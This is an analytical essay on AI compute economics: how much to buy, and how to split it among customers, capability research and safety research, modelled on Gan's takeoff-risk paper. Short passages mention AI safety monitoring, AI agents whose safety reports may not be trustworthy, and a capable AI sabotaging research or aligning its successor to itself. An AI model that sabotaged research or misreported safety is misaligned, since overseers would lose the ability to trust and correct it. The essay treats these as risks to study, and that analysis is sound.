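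In November, Anthropic disclosed a total of $900.9 billion, of which $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027 and much of the rest extends to 2045, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). The published totals cover different things. For example, MarketWatch's October estimate of $807 billion combined fixed commitments with spending that may never happen, as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* points out.

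Anthropic's income is much less certain than its bills. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that most of the company's revenue depends on how much customers use its models, and that the company has warned investors that slow growth could leave it short of cash and more likely to default. Kahn (2026) stresses in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time.

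A company can also lose money by having too little compute. It then has to limit usage, delay new customers or buy scarce capacity elsewhere, probably at a higher price, as an analyst explains in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*. Even a company that ordered enough can run short if a data centre opens late.

### The newsvendor rule

A newsvendor has to order papers before knowing how many people will want one. They lose a sale for every paper they are short and waste every paper left over. Economists have a rule for this problem that also applies to compute.

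Let Q be the number of chips a company buys and F(Q) the probability that customers turn out to need Q chips or fewer. The shortage cost, S, is the profit the company loses for each chip it lacks. The surplus cost, U, is its loss on each chip that customers don't need. One more chip saves S with probability 1 − F(Q) and loses U with probability F(Q). The company should therefore keep buying while S × (1 − F(Q)) is greater than U × F(Q), and stop when the two are equal. Rearranging gives

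F(Q) = S / (S + U).

Suppose a chip costs $2 an hour and customers who need it pay $4. If they don't need it, the company's researchers can use it for work worth $1. The shortage cost is $2 and the surplus cost is $1, so the company should buy up to the point where F(Q) is 2/3, the 67th percentile of its demand forecast. If demand is equally likely to fall anywhere between 100,000 and 400,000 chips, it should buy 300,000, which is 50,000 more than the average forecast. Even when it buys the right number, it will have more chips than its customers need two times out of three.

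The answer depends heavily on what the company can do with a surplus:

| Value of a surplus chip-hour | Surplus cost | Percentile of the forecast | Chips to buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $2 | 50th | 250,000 |
| $1 | $1 | 67th | 300,000 |
| $1.50 | $0.50 | 80th | 340,000 |

Anthropic's recent profit margins imply a high percentile. Tom's Hardware calculates that Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026, after the cost of serving customers. Even if surplus compute were worthless, the rule would give the 85th percentile. Subtracting partner fees and marketing too leaves 66 cents, which would give a percentile a little above the 80th. But these are average margins from a period of shortage. Additional customers may pay less, and prices would probably fall if every company had plenty of chips.

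The cost of surplus compute also depends on the kind of chip. A ratings analyst cited in UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* says Google's specialised chips, called TPUs, are riskier to lease to somebody else than Nvidia's because fewer companies can use them. A company can also be short of one kind of compute while paying for another that it can't use well. Anthropic has warned that it may hold capacity unsuited to its needs.

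Flexible contracts reduce the cost of surplus chips. CNA reports that Anthropic can cancel most of its agreements with xAI, worth up to $84.5 billion, with 90 days' notice. Suppose the company in the example can also rent chips at $2.60 an hour and pay only for the hours it needs. A chip on a fixed contract is then cheaper only if customers are more than 62.5 percent likely to need it, so the company should buy 212,500 chips on fixed contracts and rent the rest as demand appears. In practice, a supplier may not have chips available when demand is high and the company most needs them.

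### When a surplus could ruin the buyer

The basic rule treats the last surplus chip as no worse than the first. But a large enough surplus can bankrupt a company, and its owners then lose far more than the cost of the unused chips. Let L be the expected loss from insolvency that one more chip adds, meaning the increase in the probability of insolvency multiplied by the value that insolvency would destroy. The company should now buy until

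F(Q) = (S − L) / (S + U).

Suppose the company in the example would fail if it had more than 120,000 surplus chips for a year. If it buys 300,000, it will fail if demand is below 180,000, which has a 27 percent chance of happening. If failure would destroy another $1.3 billion of value, each additional chip adds an expected loss of about $0.50 per chip-hour. The company should then buy only up to the 50th percentile of forecast demand, or 250,000 chips, which reduces the risk of failure to 10 percent. If failure would destroy more than about $2.1 billion, it should stop at 220,000, the largest purchase it is certain to survive. This is the 40th percentile, which is below the average forecast even though a shortage still costs twice as much per chip as a surplus.

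According to Epoch AI, Broadcom and Google have agreed to absorb some of the losses if Anthropic or its data-centre partner Fluidstack stops paying, which makes borrowing cheaper. In one $63 billion deal, Broadcom could have to pay about $43 billion, UA.News reports. Such guarantees let a company buy more compute than it could if lenders bore the whole risk. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh of Columbia Business School warns that the guarantees may protect individual lenders while concentrating risk in the wider financial system.

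Suppliers can also take on this risk by relying on a few large customers. On its January 28, 2026 earnings call, Microsoft (2026) told investors that it had already sold many of its new AI chips for their entire useful life, and so did not risk an unsold surplus. But about 45 percent of its $625 billion in contracted future revenue was due from OpenAI, so Microsoft still depends on OpenAI being able to pay.

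### Brockman and Amodei on how much to buy

Greg Brockman told Kim, "There's not going to be enough compute in the world to meet the demand." According to Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI's Plan To Win*, he estimated at a 2026 conference that perhaps 10 to 20 million people were using AI agents, while ChatGPT had about a billion users. If all ChatGPT users used agents as much as current agent users do, demand would grow 50- to 100-fold, and Brockman expects each person to use agents more. He also suggested that if rival companies' models keep improving quickly and at about the same rate, the company with the most compute will win.

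If Brockman is right, a company that buys too little compute loses its position in the market as well as this year's sales, while a surplus is unlikely to last. His case is weaker if demand is lower than expected across the whole industry. OpenAI could still give its surplus to researchers, but if it tried to rent out the chips, its competitors would be doing the same, and rental prices would fall when it most needed the money.

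Amodei argued for restraint in buying compute in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel (Ma, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*, February 14, 2026). Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown tenfold each year and was about $10 billion at the start of 2026. At that rate it would reach $1 trillion by the end of 2027, but Amodei refused to buy $1 trillion of compute a year on this assumption. Revenue would be only $250 billion by then if it grew fivefold each year, and $100 billion if the $1 trillion arrived a year late. If he bought that much compute and revenue reached even $800 billion, he said, "there's no hedge on earth that could stop me from going bankrupt".

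He chose an amount that would meet strong demand, though not another two years of tenfold growth, and that would put Anthropic in financial trouble only if things went very badly. He accused some other, unnamed companies of not having "written down the spreadsheet". He also expects a delay between very capable AI and the revenue from it. An AI system might invent a medicine quickly, for example, but people would still have to test, approve, manufacture and distribute it.

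Patel objected that anyone who expects AI to match a country of geniuses within a few years should want far more compute. Amodei asked whether $1 trillion of compute a year would bring much more than $300 billion. Patel replied that it would if a competitor was buying $1 trillion. Amodei conceded some gain, but said that the larger buyer might go bankrupt first. Brockman and Amodei can both accept the newsvendor rule and still disagree, because Amodei assumes a wider range of possible demand and a greater loss from a large surplus.

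Demand for Anthropic's models in 2026 has so far supported Brockman's view. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.96 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, or about $68 billion a year. Tenfold annual growth from $10 billion would have brought the annual rate to only about $42 billion by the middle of that quarter. Anthropic turned out to have ordered too little for 2026 and had to buy expensive capacity at short notice. That doesn't prove Amodei decided poorly, since even a company that buys at the 67th percentile should run short one year in three.

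OpenAI's experience early in the year supports Amodei's caution. It had committed to about $600 billion of future spending but missed internal targets for users and revenue. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told other leaders she worried that OpenAI might be unable to pay for future compute contracts if revenue did not grow fast enough, according to Mint's *OpenAI Misses Key Revenue, User Targets in High-Stakes Sprint Toward IPO*, a Wall Street Journal report from April. OpenAI had just raised $122 billion and expected to spend it all within three years even if it met its ambitious revenue targets. Friar also questioned whether the investments' speed and size were justified in the near term, according to Business Today's *Why OpenAI IPO may not happen in 2026*, which cites The Information. She and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded that they were "totally aligned on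 buying as much compute as we can".

OpenAI continued to expand its plans, giving investors a compute target of $600 billion in February and $856 billion in July (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). Over the same period, its forecast of how much cash it would use improved to $278 billion. OpenAI was evidently giving investors a more optimistic account of its finances by July, but a forecast can't show whether customers will provide the money.

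Anthropic has also moved closer to Brockman's position than Amodei's interview suggests. Tom's Hardware estimates that its five largest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity. That is about one and a half times Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue. UA.News reports that the company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and bank credit at the end of September, more than twice the $70.7 billion due over the following year. Anthropic could therefore survive a bad year, but several years of weak growth would be much harder because the larger bills come later.

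### Dividing compute between customers and research

In Amodei's account, a company buys compute with a target split between customers and research in mind, but demand determines the actual split. He gave Dwarkesh Patel a simplified example of a company that spends $100 billion a year on compute, half of it on serving customers, who pay $150 billion, so the company makes a profit of $50 billion. If demand is lower than expected, researchers get more chips and profit falls, and the reverse happens if demand is higher.

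Anthropic's own accounts don't fit this description well, because the share of its compute spending that went to serving customers fell even though demand exceeded supply. When customers and research together need more compute than the company has, somebody has to decide how to divide it.

The standard economic rule is to divide compute so that the last unit is worth the same in each use. If the last 1,000 chips serving customers produce $3 of value per chip-hour and would produce $5 in research, the company gains by moving them. As it moves more, researchers start on less promising experiments and the company turns away more valuable customers. It should stop when the two values are equal.

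The average value of each use of compute can mislead managers who are deciding how to divide it. Anthropic earned nearly $7 of revenue for each dollar it spent on serving customers in the first half of 2026. Its managers can't infer from this what another dollar would earn, because that dollar might go towards serving people who pay much less.

Amodei assumes that research has logarithmic returns, meaning that each doubling of research compute adds about the same amount of progress. Suppose the value of serving customers follows the same pattern. A company with 100 units of compute that gives r to research and s to customers then gets a total value of

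a × ln(r) + b × ln(s),

where a and b are the importance of each use. The last unit is worth a/r in research and b/s in serving customers, and these are equal when research has a share of a/(a + b). If the two uses are equally important, each should get 50 units. Giving research 70 instead multiplies its compute by 1.4 and adds 0.34 to the total, but serving customers with only 30 loses 0.51. If research is twice as important, it should get two-thirds.

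These assumptions lead to Amodei's conclusion that research should get a substantial share, far from both 5 and 95 percent, but they don't determine whether that share should be 40 or 70 percent. Patel thought research deserved more than half if AI progress is fast. He and Amodei disagree about the size of *a* relative to *b*, which no company can observe directly.

Customers pay immediately, while research may take years to earn money, if it ever does. Suppose a chip-hour would earn $2 of profit from customers now, or have a 5 percent chance of producing $60 in two years if used for research. At a discount rate of 20 percent a year, that chance is worth $2.08 today, so research should get the hour. If the chance is 4 percent, it is worth $1.67, and the customer should get the hour. The right choice therefore depends on a difference of one percentage point, which nobody can reliably detect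 when an experiment begins.

The same difficulty affects loans of research chips to product launches. The three-week loan in the earlier example was about 10 million chip-hours. If it earns an extra $2 per chip-hour, managers will see a gain of $20 million within a month, but they won't see what the organisation lost by postponing or dropping experiments. Before lending the chips, managers can ask research leaders whether they would pay $20 million to avoid the delay, which doesn't require an exact value for the lost research.

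### What speaks for each use

Revenue pays for later compute. A company without customers could not raise money or sign new contracts, as Amodei told Patel, so even someone who cares only about research should want it to have them. Missing a revenue target can also make compute more expensive. UA.News reports that Anthropic may pay Broadcom for some leases with notes that carry 9 percent interest, rising to 13 percent if Anthropic fails to meet revenue conditions.

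Customers also need a reliable service. Mint reported that a shortage of compute at Anthropic and other AI companies in the spring of 2026 led to outages and rationing, which annoyed programmers and other heavy users. A company that refuses a request loses one sale, but repeated outages may drive a customer to a competitor for good. So the last chips assigned to existing customers may be worth much more than the day's revenue from the requests they serve.

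Existing models also benefit many people outside the AI industry. Microsoft told investors in January that its medical assistant, Dragon Copilot, had helped document 21 million patient encounters in a quarter. Many businesses still use AI only for basic tasks that older models can do, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026). These businesses could gain a great deal without a new model, but more chips would not help them much if they are not ready to use the extra capacity.

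Competition is the first reason to spend compute on research. Observer argues that cheaper, high-quality models arrive every month and that several can do most business tasks equally well. Patel suggested that a company that stopped training new models would be profitable for two months and then lose its margins. But spending more on research does not guarantee a better model. According to Financial Express, Anthropic has warned investors that any training run may fail, wasting many millions of dollars and weeks or months of work.

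Some research helps customers quickly by making models cheaper to run. Microsoft said it had got 50 percent more work out of its chips when running OpenAI's models for its Copilot products. For that service, this had the same effect as adding 50 percent more chips. A company that always gave customers priority over research could miss such improvements and end up serving fewer customers.

Researchers also want to work where they can get enough compute, as Noam Shazeer's departure from Google may illustrate. Managers who take chips from research have to consider that they may lose researchers as well as experiments, and that those researchers may join a competitor.

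A company that divides its chips so that the last one in each use is worth the same to the company may still give capability research more than is good for everyone else. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that companies must slow the improvement of AI capabilities, citing risks including loss of control, misuse and economic disruption. If he is right, the last chip in capability research is worth less to society than to the company, and some of the chips used for that research would do more good serving customers. But Anthropic does not intend to slow down on its own, as Zvi notes, because it expects to lose ground to competitors that continue.

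### Microsoft and Sora

In January 2026, Microsoft explained to investors how it divided its compute. Revenue from Azure, its cloud service, had grown 39 percent in a year, but customers wanted more capacity than Microsoft had. Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, said that Microsoft first covered the growing use of its own products, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot and GitHub Copilot, then research and product development, and gave Azure customers the remainder. She said that if all the AI chips that came online in the previous two quarters had gone to Azure, its revenue would have grown by over 40 percent.

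Satya Nadella, the chief executive, said Microsoft wanted the best combination of customers by lifetime value, rather than to maximise just one business. Lifetime value is the profit a customer brings over the whole relationship. This approach is close to the equal-value rule, because it counts later profits as well as this quarter's. Hood's order of priority departs from the rule, because a company that always supplies its own products first may give them chips that would be worth more to an Azure customer. Microsoft does not seem to follow the order rigidly, since it moved some capacity to Azure during the same quarter after making its systems more efficient. But outsiders can't check Microsoft's estimates of lifetime value, and an optimistic estimate could justify almost any division.

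OpenAI's decision to close Sora, its video service, was a choice between products as well as between customers and research. Mint reported that the company was cutting costs while its programming tool, Codex, was growing quickly. Brockman also cited the shortage of compute. The two explanations are related, because a company that must pay for its chips whether or not it uses them saves little by leaving them idle. If OpenAI's contracts worked this way, the gain from closing Sora depended mostly on how the company used the chips next, and neither explanation shows whether they went to Codex, research or something else.

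Under the equal-value rule, a company would normally shrink a product before closing it, for example by raising prices or limiting the number of videos each user can make. Closing it makes sense if even its most valuable use of a chip is worth less than what another chip would add elsewhere, or if running it at any size takes too much staff time. Brockman's statement that OpenAI was concentrating on fewer things suggests that staff time was part of the reason.

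## How much compute safety research should get, and who should give it up

A company that wants to do more safety research has to take the compute from its customers or from capability research. Even a small shift is expensive. According to Epoch AI, Greg Brockman testified that OpenAI would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. One percent of that is $500 million, which buys 250 million chip-hours at $2 each. The final training run of GPT-4.5 probably used a similar amount, between 86 million and 396 million chip-hours.

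### What safety research gets now

Anthropic estimated that safety took about 6 percent of its research compute in one week of 2026. Gan reports that the company relied on best-effort labels for that week's work, and that it normally plans its compute as a whole rather than by workload. A single week may also be unrepresentative, because safety's share would look smaller than usual during a large training run and larger when the safety team was testing a model before its release. The 6 percent is a share of research compute only, so if research took 70 percent of Anthropic's compute that week, safety got about 4 percent of the total.

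OpenAI said in August 2026 that its new safety monitoring adds about 20 percent compute overhead (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). A job that needed 1,000 chips would then need about 1,200 to run at the same speed. If a company monitored jobs that took 30 percent of its compute, the monitoring would take another 6 percent. A company that had reported a safety share of 6 percent could therefore double it just by counting the monitoring.

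Publications are an even rougher guide. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used an AI model to judge by title whether companies' research outputs were about safety. This method gives the same weight to a paper that needed ten chips and one that needed ten thousand. A company may also publish its safety work and keep its capability work secret. Comparisons between companies are unreliable too, because Google DeepMind's titles came from an index of papers, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's came from their websites.

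In 2024, as Gan notes, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a much larger share, with companies spending at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. If Anthropic applied that fraction to its research compute, safety's share would rise more than fivefold from 6 percent. But those budgets also pay for staff, and the proposal covers more than safety research, so a company might meet it while giving safety research less than a third of its research compute.

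### What more compute would buy

Some safety research needs as many chips as capability research. For example, testing whether an alignment method still works on a large model requires training or retraining one. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of regulatory proposals from a forecasting group, distinguishes compute that safety researchers need in advance, for experiments, from compute they need while a model is running, such as to monitor it better. Extra chips help less with deciding what to test or working out how a model might deceive its overseers. A safety team that is short of people or ideas will use extra chips on less valuable experiments.

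AI agents now let a company use compute to make up for some of the staff it lacks. According to *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in September 2026. A safety team with plenty of chips and few staff could have agents write code, run experiments and read logs, but people would still have to check the results. Checking is often harder in safety research than in capability research, where a better test score is some evidence that an idea works. If agents report that a new model is safe, people have to decide whether to trust the agents, which may have the same faults as the model. The AI Futures Project also worries that a capable enough AI could sabotage research and align the next model to itself. How much compute a safety team can use well may therefore depend on how much of the agents' work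 its staff can check.

A small reduction in risk can justify a lot of compute if the possible harm is large. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, and 1% of OpenAI's compute would produce $500 million of value in its present use. Moving that compute to safety research is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than 1 in 20,000. A company worth $1 trillion that counts only its own losses would need a reduction ten times as large, because it can lose at most its own value. Nobody can measure changes in risk this small, so both supporters and opponents of moving the compute have to rely on judgement.

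One reason to protect capability research is that people may need better models to defend themselves. In September 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called this the best argument he knew for continuing to train much smarter models quickly (quoted in Willison, 2026). He expects powerful, aligned AI to secure infrastructure, stop rogue agents in real time and invent new protective measures. He also called racing ahead at all costs absurd. His argument depends on the defensive models being aligned, so it supports faster capability research only as long as safety research keeps up.

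### Capability spillover

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a well-known example of capability spillover. Researchers concerned with safety helped develop this training method to make AI systems do what people want. It later made chatbots such as ChatGPT far more useful and helped AI companies grow.

The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capability work, and expects regulators to find it very hard to separate the two. In one of its calculations, a company gives 25 percent of its compute to safety research, which advances capability as much as putting another 5 percent into capability research would, or a fifth as much per unit of compute.

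At that rate, the effect of a larger safety share depends on where the compute comes from. If a company moves 10 percent of its compute from capability research to safety, capability research loses the equivalent of 8 percent. If it takes the 10 percent from serving customers instead, capability research gains the equivalent of 2 percent, and more dangerous models arrive slightly sooner. Spillover also gives companies a reason to label profitable capability work as safety research if they have promised a certain share of compute to safety.

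### Gan's model

Gan modelled the choice between taking compute for safety research from customers and taking it from capability research. The model covers one company during the takeoff period. At full speed, the company gives 50 percent of its compute to capability research, 5 percent to safety and 45 percent to customers, and reaches the end of the period in 18 months. Safety therefore starts with about 9 percent of research compute, a larger share than Anthropic estimated for its own labelled week.

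Capability progresses according to

pace of progress = productivity of research × √(compute used for capability research).

Productivity rises tenfold over the period, and the company's total compute doubles every six months.

Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later danger. If safety gets s percent of the company's compute, knowledge grows each month by

0.086 × (½ + ½ × √(s/5)).

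An increase of 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, halves the danger at every later date. The first ½ stands for what the company learns without dedicated compute, for example by studying models already in use. The second ½ reflects the diminishing returns to dedicated compute. The company halves later danger every 8.0 months if safety gets a 5 percent share, every 6.7 months at 10 percent, and every 5.9 months at 14.8 percent. Tripling safety's compute therefore speeds up learning by little more than a third.

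The danger in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Slowing down exposes a company to the state risk of existing models for longer, and does not by itself change the total step risk from gains in capability. But it also gives the company more time to build safety knowledge before each new level of capability, which reduces both risks. At full speed, three-quarters of the danger comes in the second half of the progress towards the endpoint.

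Customers' benefit is proportional to the quality of the models times the square root of the compute customers get, so losing 22 percent of their compute reduces their benefit by only about 11.5 percent. A regulator limits this loss, in Gan's main case to 11.5 percent of the benefit customers would get during the takeoff period at full speed. The regulator also forbids the company from reaching any level of capability more than 12 months late, in case a rival overtakes it. Within these limits, the regulator looks for the division of compute that makes catastrophe least likely.

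### Why halving capability research costs four months

In Gan's model, halving a company's compute for capability research increases the time it needs from 18 months to only 22.1, rather than doubling it to 36.

Halving the compute multiplies the pace by √½, or about 0.71, rather than by 0.5. Total compute also keeps growing, so the research that the company postpones gets done later with more chips. Because compute doubles every six months, its square root doubles every 12. The company finishes after T months, where

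2^(T/12) = 1 + (2^1.5 − 1) / 0.71.

The term in brackets is the total research needed to reach the endpoint, and T comes to 22.1 months. By month 18, the slower company has done 71 percent of the work. Its growing stock of chips lets it work twice as fast as the full-speed company did at the start, not counting any help from better models, so it needs another 4.1 months to finish.

The same equation shows how much each assumption matters:

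| Delay from halving the research share | Compute stays constant | Compute doubles every six months |
|---|---|---|
| Progress is proportional to compute | 18.0 months | 5.4 months |
| Progress rises with the square root of compute | 7.5 months | 4.1 months |

The delay is short mainly because compute grows so fast. If chip supply stopped growing, a cut in research would cost much more time.

Under these assumptions, the one-third proposal would delay the endpoint by roughly two months if customers keep the compute they have. Safety's share of research compute would rise from 6 percent to a third, so capability research's share would fall from 94 to 67 percent. Whether that delay is acceptable depends on how far the company is ahead of its rivals.

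### What the extra safety compute buys

If customers give up the compute, safety research's share can rise from 5 to 14.8 percent under Gan's main limit, leaving customers with 35.2 percent. The assumed risk of catastrophe then falls from 75 to 57.7 percent. Capability research keeps its 50 percent, so its results are not delayed.

The company does better if it spends more of the safety compute early. When the compute comes from customers, the best schedule Gan found gives safety more than a third of all compute at the start. It then reduces safety's share in steps, reaching 5 percent when capability is halfway to the endpoint. Customers lose the same total benefit as before, but the risk falls to 51.0 percent. A simpler schedule, which gives safety 25.8 percent at first and 5 percent later, does nearly as well, with a risk of 52.1 percent.

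Giving compute to safety research early works better because knowledge gained in the first month reduces danger in all the later ones. Customers also lose less, since the company has less compute and worse models at the start, so a given share of compute provides less service. "Early" covers most of the takeoff period because progress is slow at first. At full speed, the company is only halfway to the endpoint after about 15 of the 18 months.

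Larger sacrifices reduce the risk further, but with diminishing returns:

| Limit on customers' loss | Safety's share if constant | Risk with a constant share | Risk with early spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| None taken | 5% | 75.0% | – |
| 11.5% | 14.8% | 57.7% | 51.0% |
| 34.5% | 30.7% | 40.9% | 36.0% |
| 69.1% | 45.7% | 31.2% | 30.0% |

If safety research gets a constant share of compute, taking away the first 11.5 percent of customers' benefit yields a reduction of 17 percentage points. Taking away the next 23 percent yields about the same reduction, and the 35 percent after that brings only 10 points. The model can't determine the right share for safety research, because somebody must first decide how much benefit customers should lose.

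### Whether customers or researchers should give it up

Taking compute from customers makes their service somewhat worse immediately but doesn't delay new models. If the compute comes from capability research, customers keep their present service but wait longer for better models. When safety research gets 14.8 percent of the compute, each further percentage point taken from capability research delays the endpoint by about three days. The delay gives safety research more time, so taking the point from capability research reduces total danger by 25 percent more than taking it from customers.

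Whether that extra safety justifies the delay depends on how much customers gain when the company reaches the endpoint. The company then no longer needs capability research, which frees the chips used for it. If customers can use them all, their share of compute rises from 35 to 95 percent and their benefit rises by 64 percent, a gain that each day of delay postpones. But if the chips suit only training, or customers have no use for more service, their share returns to 45 percent and their benefit rises by only 13 percent, so they lose little from the delay.

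The figures below use Gan's index of benefit to customers, in which the takeoff period at full speed is worth 31.3 units. Danger figures are totals over the takeoff period.

| Source of one more percentage point for safety | Cost to customers | Reduction in danger | Reduction per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.39 | 0.033 | 0.084 |
| Capability research, if customers can later use all the freed compute | 0.66 | 0.041 | 0.062 |
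| Capability research, if they can use none of it | 0.37 | 0.041 | 0.111 |

Customers and capability research are equally good sources of compute for safety research if customers could use 63.5 percent of all compute after the endpoint. Customers are the better source if they could use more than that, but capability research should give up compute too if they could use less.

With Gan's main limit, choosing the wrong source of compute matters less than giving it up too late. Even if customers can't use the freed compute, the best schedule that also cuts research reduces the risk only from 51.0 to 50.1 percent. The source matters more when the sacrifice is larger, because each further chip customers lose is worth more to them as their share shrinks, while the loss from slowing research doesn't grow in the same way. Once customers' losses reach about 30 percent, taking chips from capability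 research sacrifices less than taking more from customers, even if customers could use every freed chip. At the largest limit in the table above, also cutting research lowers the risk from 30.0 to 21.1 percent if customers can use every freed chip, and to 14.5 percent if they can't use them.

Capability work has sometimes given way to safety work. In August 2026 OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it intended to release, while it made its research environments more secure and extended its monitoring, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. Such a pause doesn't necessarily give safety researchers more chips, but in Gan's model it can still help by giving them more time before the next gain in capability.

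### What Anthropic's accounts imply

A percentage point of compute matters less to capability research when it already has a large share. Gan calculates that if capability research has more than 64 percent of a company's compute, some of that should go to safety, however much compute customers could use later. If capability research has less than 42 percent, the compute for safety should come from customers' share, even if customers could not use more after the endpoint.

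Anthropic spent at most 27 percent of its compute budget on paying customers in the first half of 2026, so at least 73 percent went to other uses. Gan therefore concludes that extra safety compute at Anthropic should come from capability research. In 2025, the share going to other uses was at least 62 percent, a minimum just below the point at which Gan's conclusion changes.

The 73 percent includes more than capability research. Free users accounted for up to 7 percentage points. Subtracting all 7 leaves 66 percent, and if safety took 6 percent of that, about 62 percent remains. Some of that is internal use unrelated to research. The true share could still be above 64 percent, because the cost of serving customers includes some expenses other than compute. Anthropic's accounts therefore put its research share close to 64 percent, but they aren't detailed enough to establish whether it is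 above or below.

Gan's other argument about Anthropic doesn't depend on this line. The company turns away customers who would pay for more service and keeps the compute for research. This suggests that it values the last chip it gives to research above the revenue that chip would earn from customers. Part of that value comes from staying ahead of rivals, which benefits Anthropic more than everyone else. A regulator who also counted the risk of catastrophe would therefore rather trim research than ration customers further. Taking the compute from customers would also lose Anthropic revenue that pays for later chips, which the model leaves out.

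### Which results depend on the assumptions

Gan takes the risk figures from the AI Futures Project, which offered 75 percent "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain how hard alignment would be. The group also suggested that regulation could reduce the risk to around 40 percent if companies had to keep the danger they pose, as estimated by independent assessors, below a limit set by the government. Gan treats this 40 percent as the result of a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period, which the group did not propose with that figure. Gan then uses it to infer how productive safety research is, which makes the research look powerful.

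The benefit of extra safety compute depends heavily on this step. If safety research is only a quarter as productive as Gan assumes and the underlying danger is unchanged, giving safety 14.5 percent of compute lowers the risk only from 97.9 percent at full speed to 96.8 percent. If it is one and a half times as productive, the same share lowers the risk from 51.1 to 30.7 percent. Gan also assumes that the danger ends at the endpoint. If it continued at its final rate and declined only as safety knowledge grew, the risk would stay above 99 percent even with the larger safety share.

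A reader who finds 75 percent too high can still use the comparison between customers and research. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent, early spending lowers it to 13.8 percent, and customers remain the cheaper source under exactly the same condition as before. The starting probability multiplies the danger from both options equally, so it can't change which is cheaper. Other assumptions can:

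| Assumption changed | Share customers must be able to use later to be the cheaper source | Who should give up compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | Depends on what customers can use |
| Full-speed risk of 25% instead of 75% | 63.5% | Depends on what customers can use |
| Capability research starts with 65% of compute | 97.4% | Research |
| Capability research starts with 35% of compute | 46.6% | Customers |
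| Nine-tenths of safety learning needs no dedicated compute | 116.0% | Research |
| Safety research is a tenth as productive | 38.2% | Customers |
| Value to customers levels off faster as their compute grows | 239.9% | Research |
| Value to customers levels off more slowly | 42.9% | Customers |

A figure above 100 percent means that taking compute from customers would lose more value than taking it from research, however much of the compute customers use. The last two rows replace the square root with the fourth root and the three-quarter power. Gan cites short-run estimates of how customers respond to the price of AI services, which imply that value levels off even faster than the fourth root does. That is a reason to take compute from research, though customers may respond differently over several years.

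The finding that safety research should get more of its compute early is more stable. Giving it more early beat a constant share by 0.5 to 8.5 percentage points in every version of the danger that Gan tried. In Gan's model, research cuts also work best at the start, because they give safety research more time before every later level of capability while the models are still fairly safe. But the AI Futures Project thinks the extra time from slowing down is most valuable late in the takeoff period, when the risk is higher and smarter AIs can help with alignment and governance.

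Much of this disagreement concerns automated safety research. Gan assumes that better models make capability research ten times as productive but safety research no more productive. Anyone who expects AI to help both about equally has reason to doubt that assumption. Safety's compute would rise relative to customers' over the period only if safety research became more than three times as productive. Even that might not be enough, because late discoveries have less remaining danger to reduce.

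Spillover also makes it harder to choose a division of compute without knowing how safety research works. Gan compared 13 versions of how it might work, and looked for one fixed division that would do reasonably well in all of them. In the versions without spillover, not knowing which was true raised the risk by at most 0.3 percentage points. With spillover at one-fifth, the AI Futures Project's figure, the increase was about 5 to 8 points, depending on the limit on customers' losses.

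Most of this loss is a missed opportunity rather than added danger. With safety at 14.5 percent of compute and research at 50 percent, spillover speeds up capability progress by only about 2 percent and raises the risk from 58.0 to 58.7 percent. But better models also reach customers sooner, which makes up for some of the service customers have lost. A regulator who knew this could give safety more compute within the same limit. Companies and regulators would therefore gain more from finding out which safety projects also improve capability than from refining their estimates of how productive safety research is.

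The model doesn't include rivals that react to the company's choices, and uses a 12-month limit on delay in their place. Under the main limit on customers' losses, no constant share, and no schedule that keeps customers' later share consistent, delays any level of capability by more than about 1.2 months. A company that leads by only a few weeks could still lose its lead. If rivals slowed down as well, the company would lose much less of its lead by cutting capability research. Taking the compute from customers avoids the delay, so a company that fears being overtaken has a reason to start there if it can afford the lost revenue.

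Gan's paper is a single-author preprint. Gan used Anthropic's model Claude to derive and check the algebra and write the simulations, then checked the output. A reader can reproduce the four-month delay with a calculator. Gan found the best schedules by numerical search and doesn't claim that no better ones exist. Gan also concludes that a company can shift a substantial share of its compute to safety with a delay of a few months or less, and this conclusion doesn't rely on the search. It holds whether the company starts with a 75 or a 5 percent risk, but it depends on compute continuing to grow quickly.

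## Deciding whether to start a large training run

Gan's model moves compute between uses a percentage point at a time. A company can't start a large training run that gradually, because thousands of connected chips have to work on one model for weeks or months. Dario Amodei said in 2024 that the first stage of training alone can take months and use tens of thousands of chips, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline*.

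The run also creates a new system, which thieves can steal and which staff may connect to the company's own computers before any customer uses it. In pretraining, the first main stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge amount of text. In the second, reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts tasks, and the training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. A model in RL often writes code and uses tools, so it can do damage while the company is still training it. Before starting an RL run, a company therefore has to ask whether it can contain its current model. Pretraining creates a new model, so before starting it the company has to ask whether it will be ready for that model once it exists.

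### Test runs and forecasts

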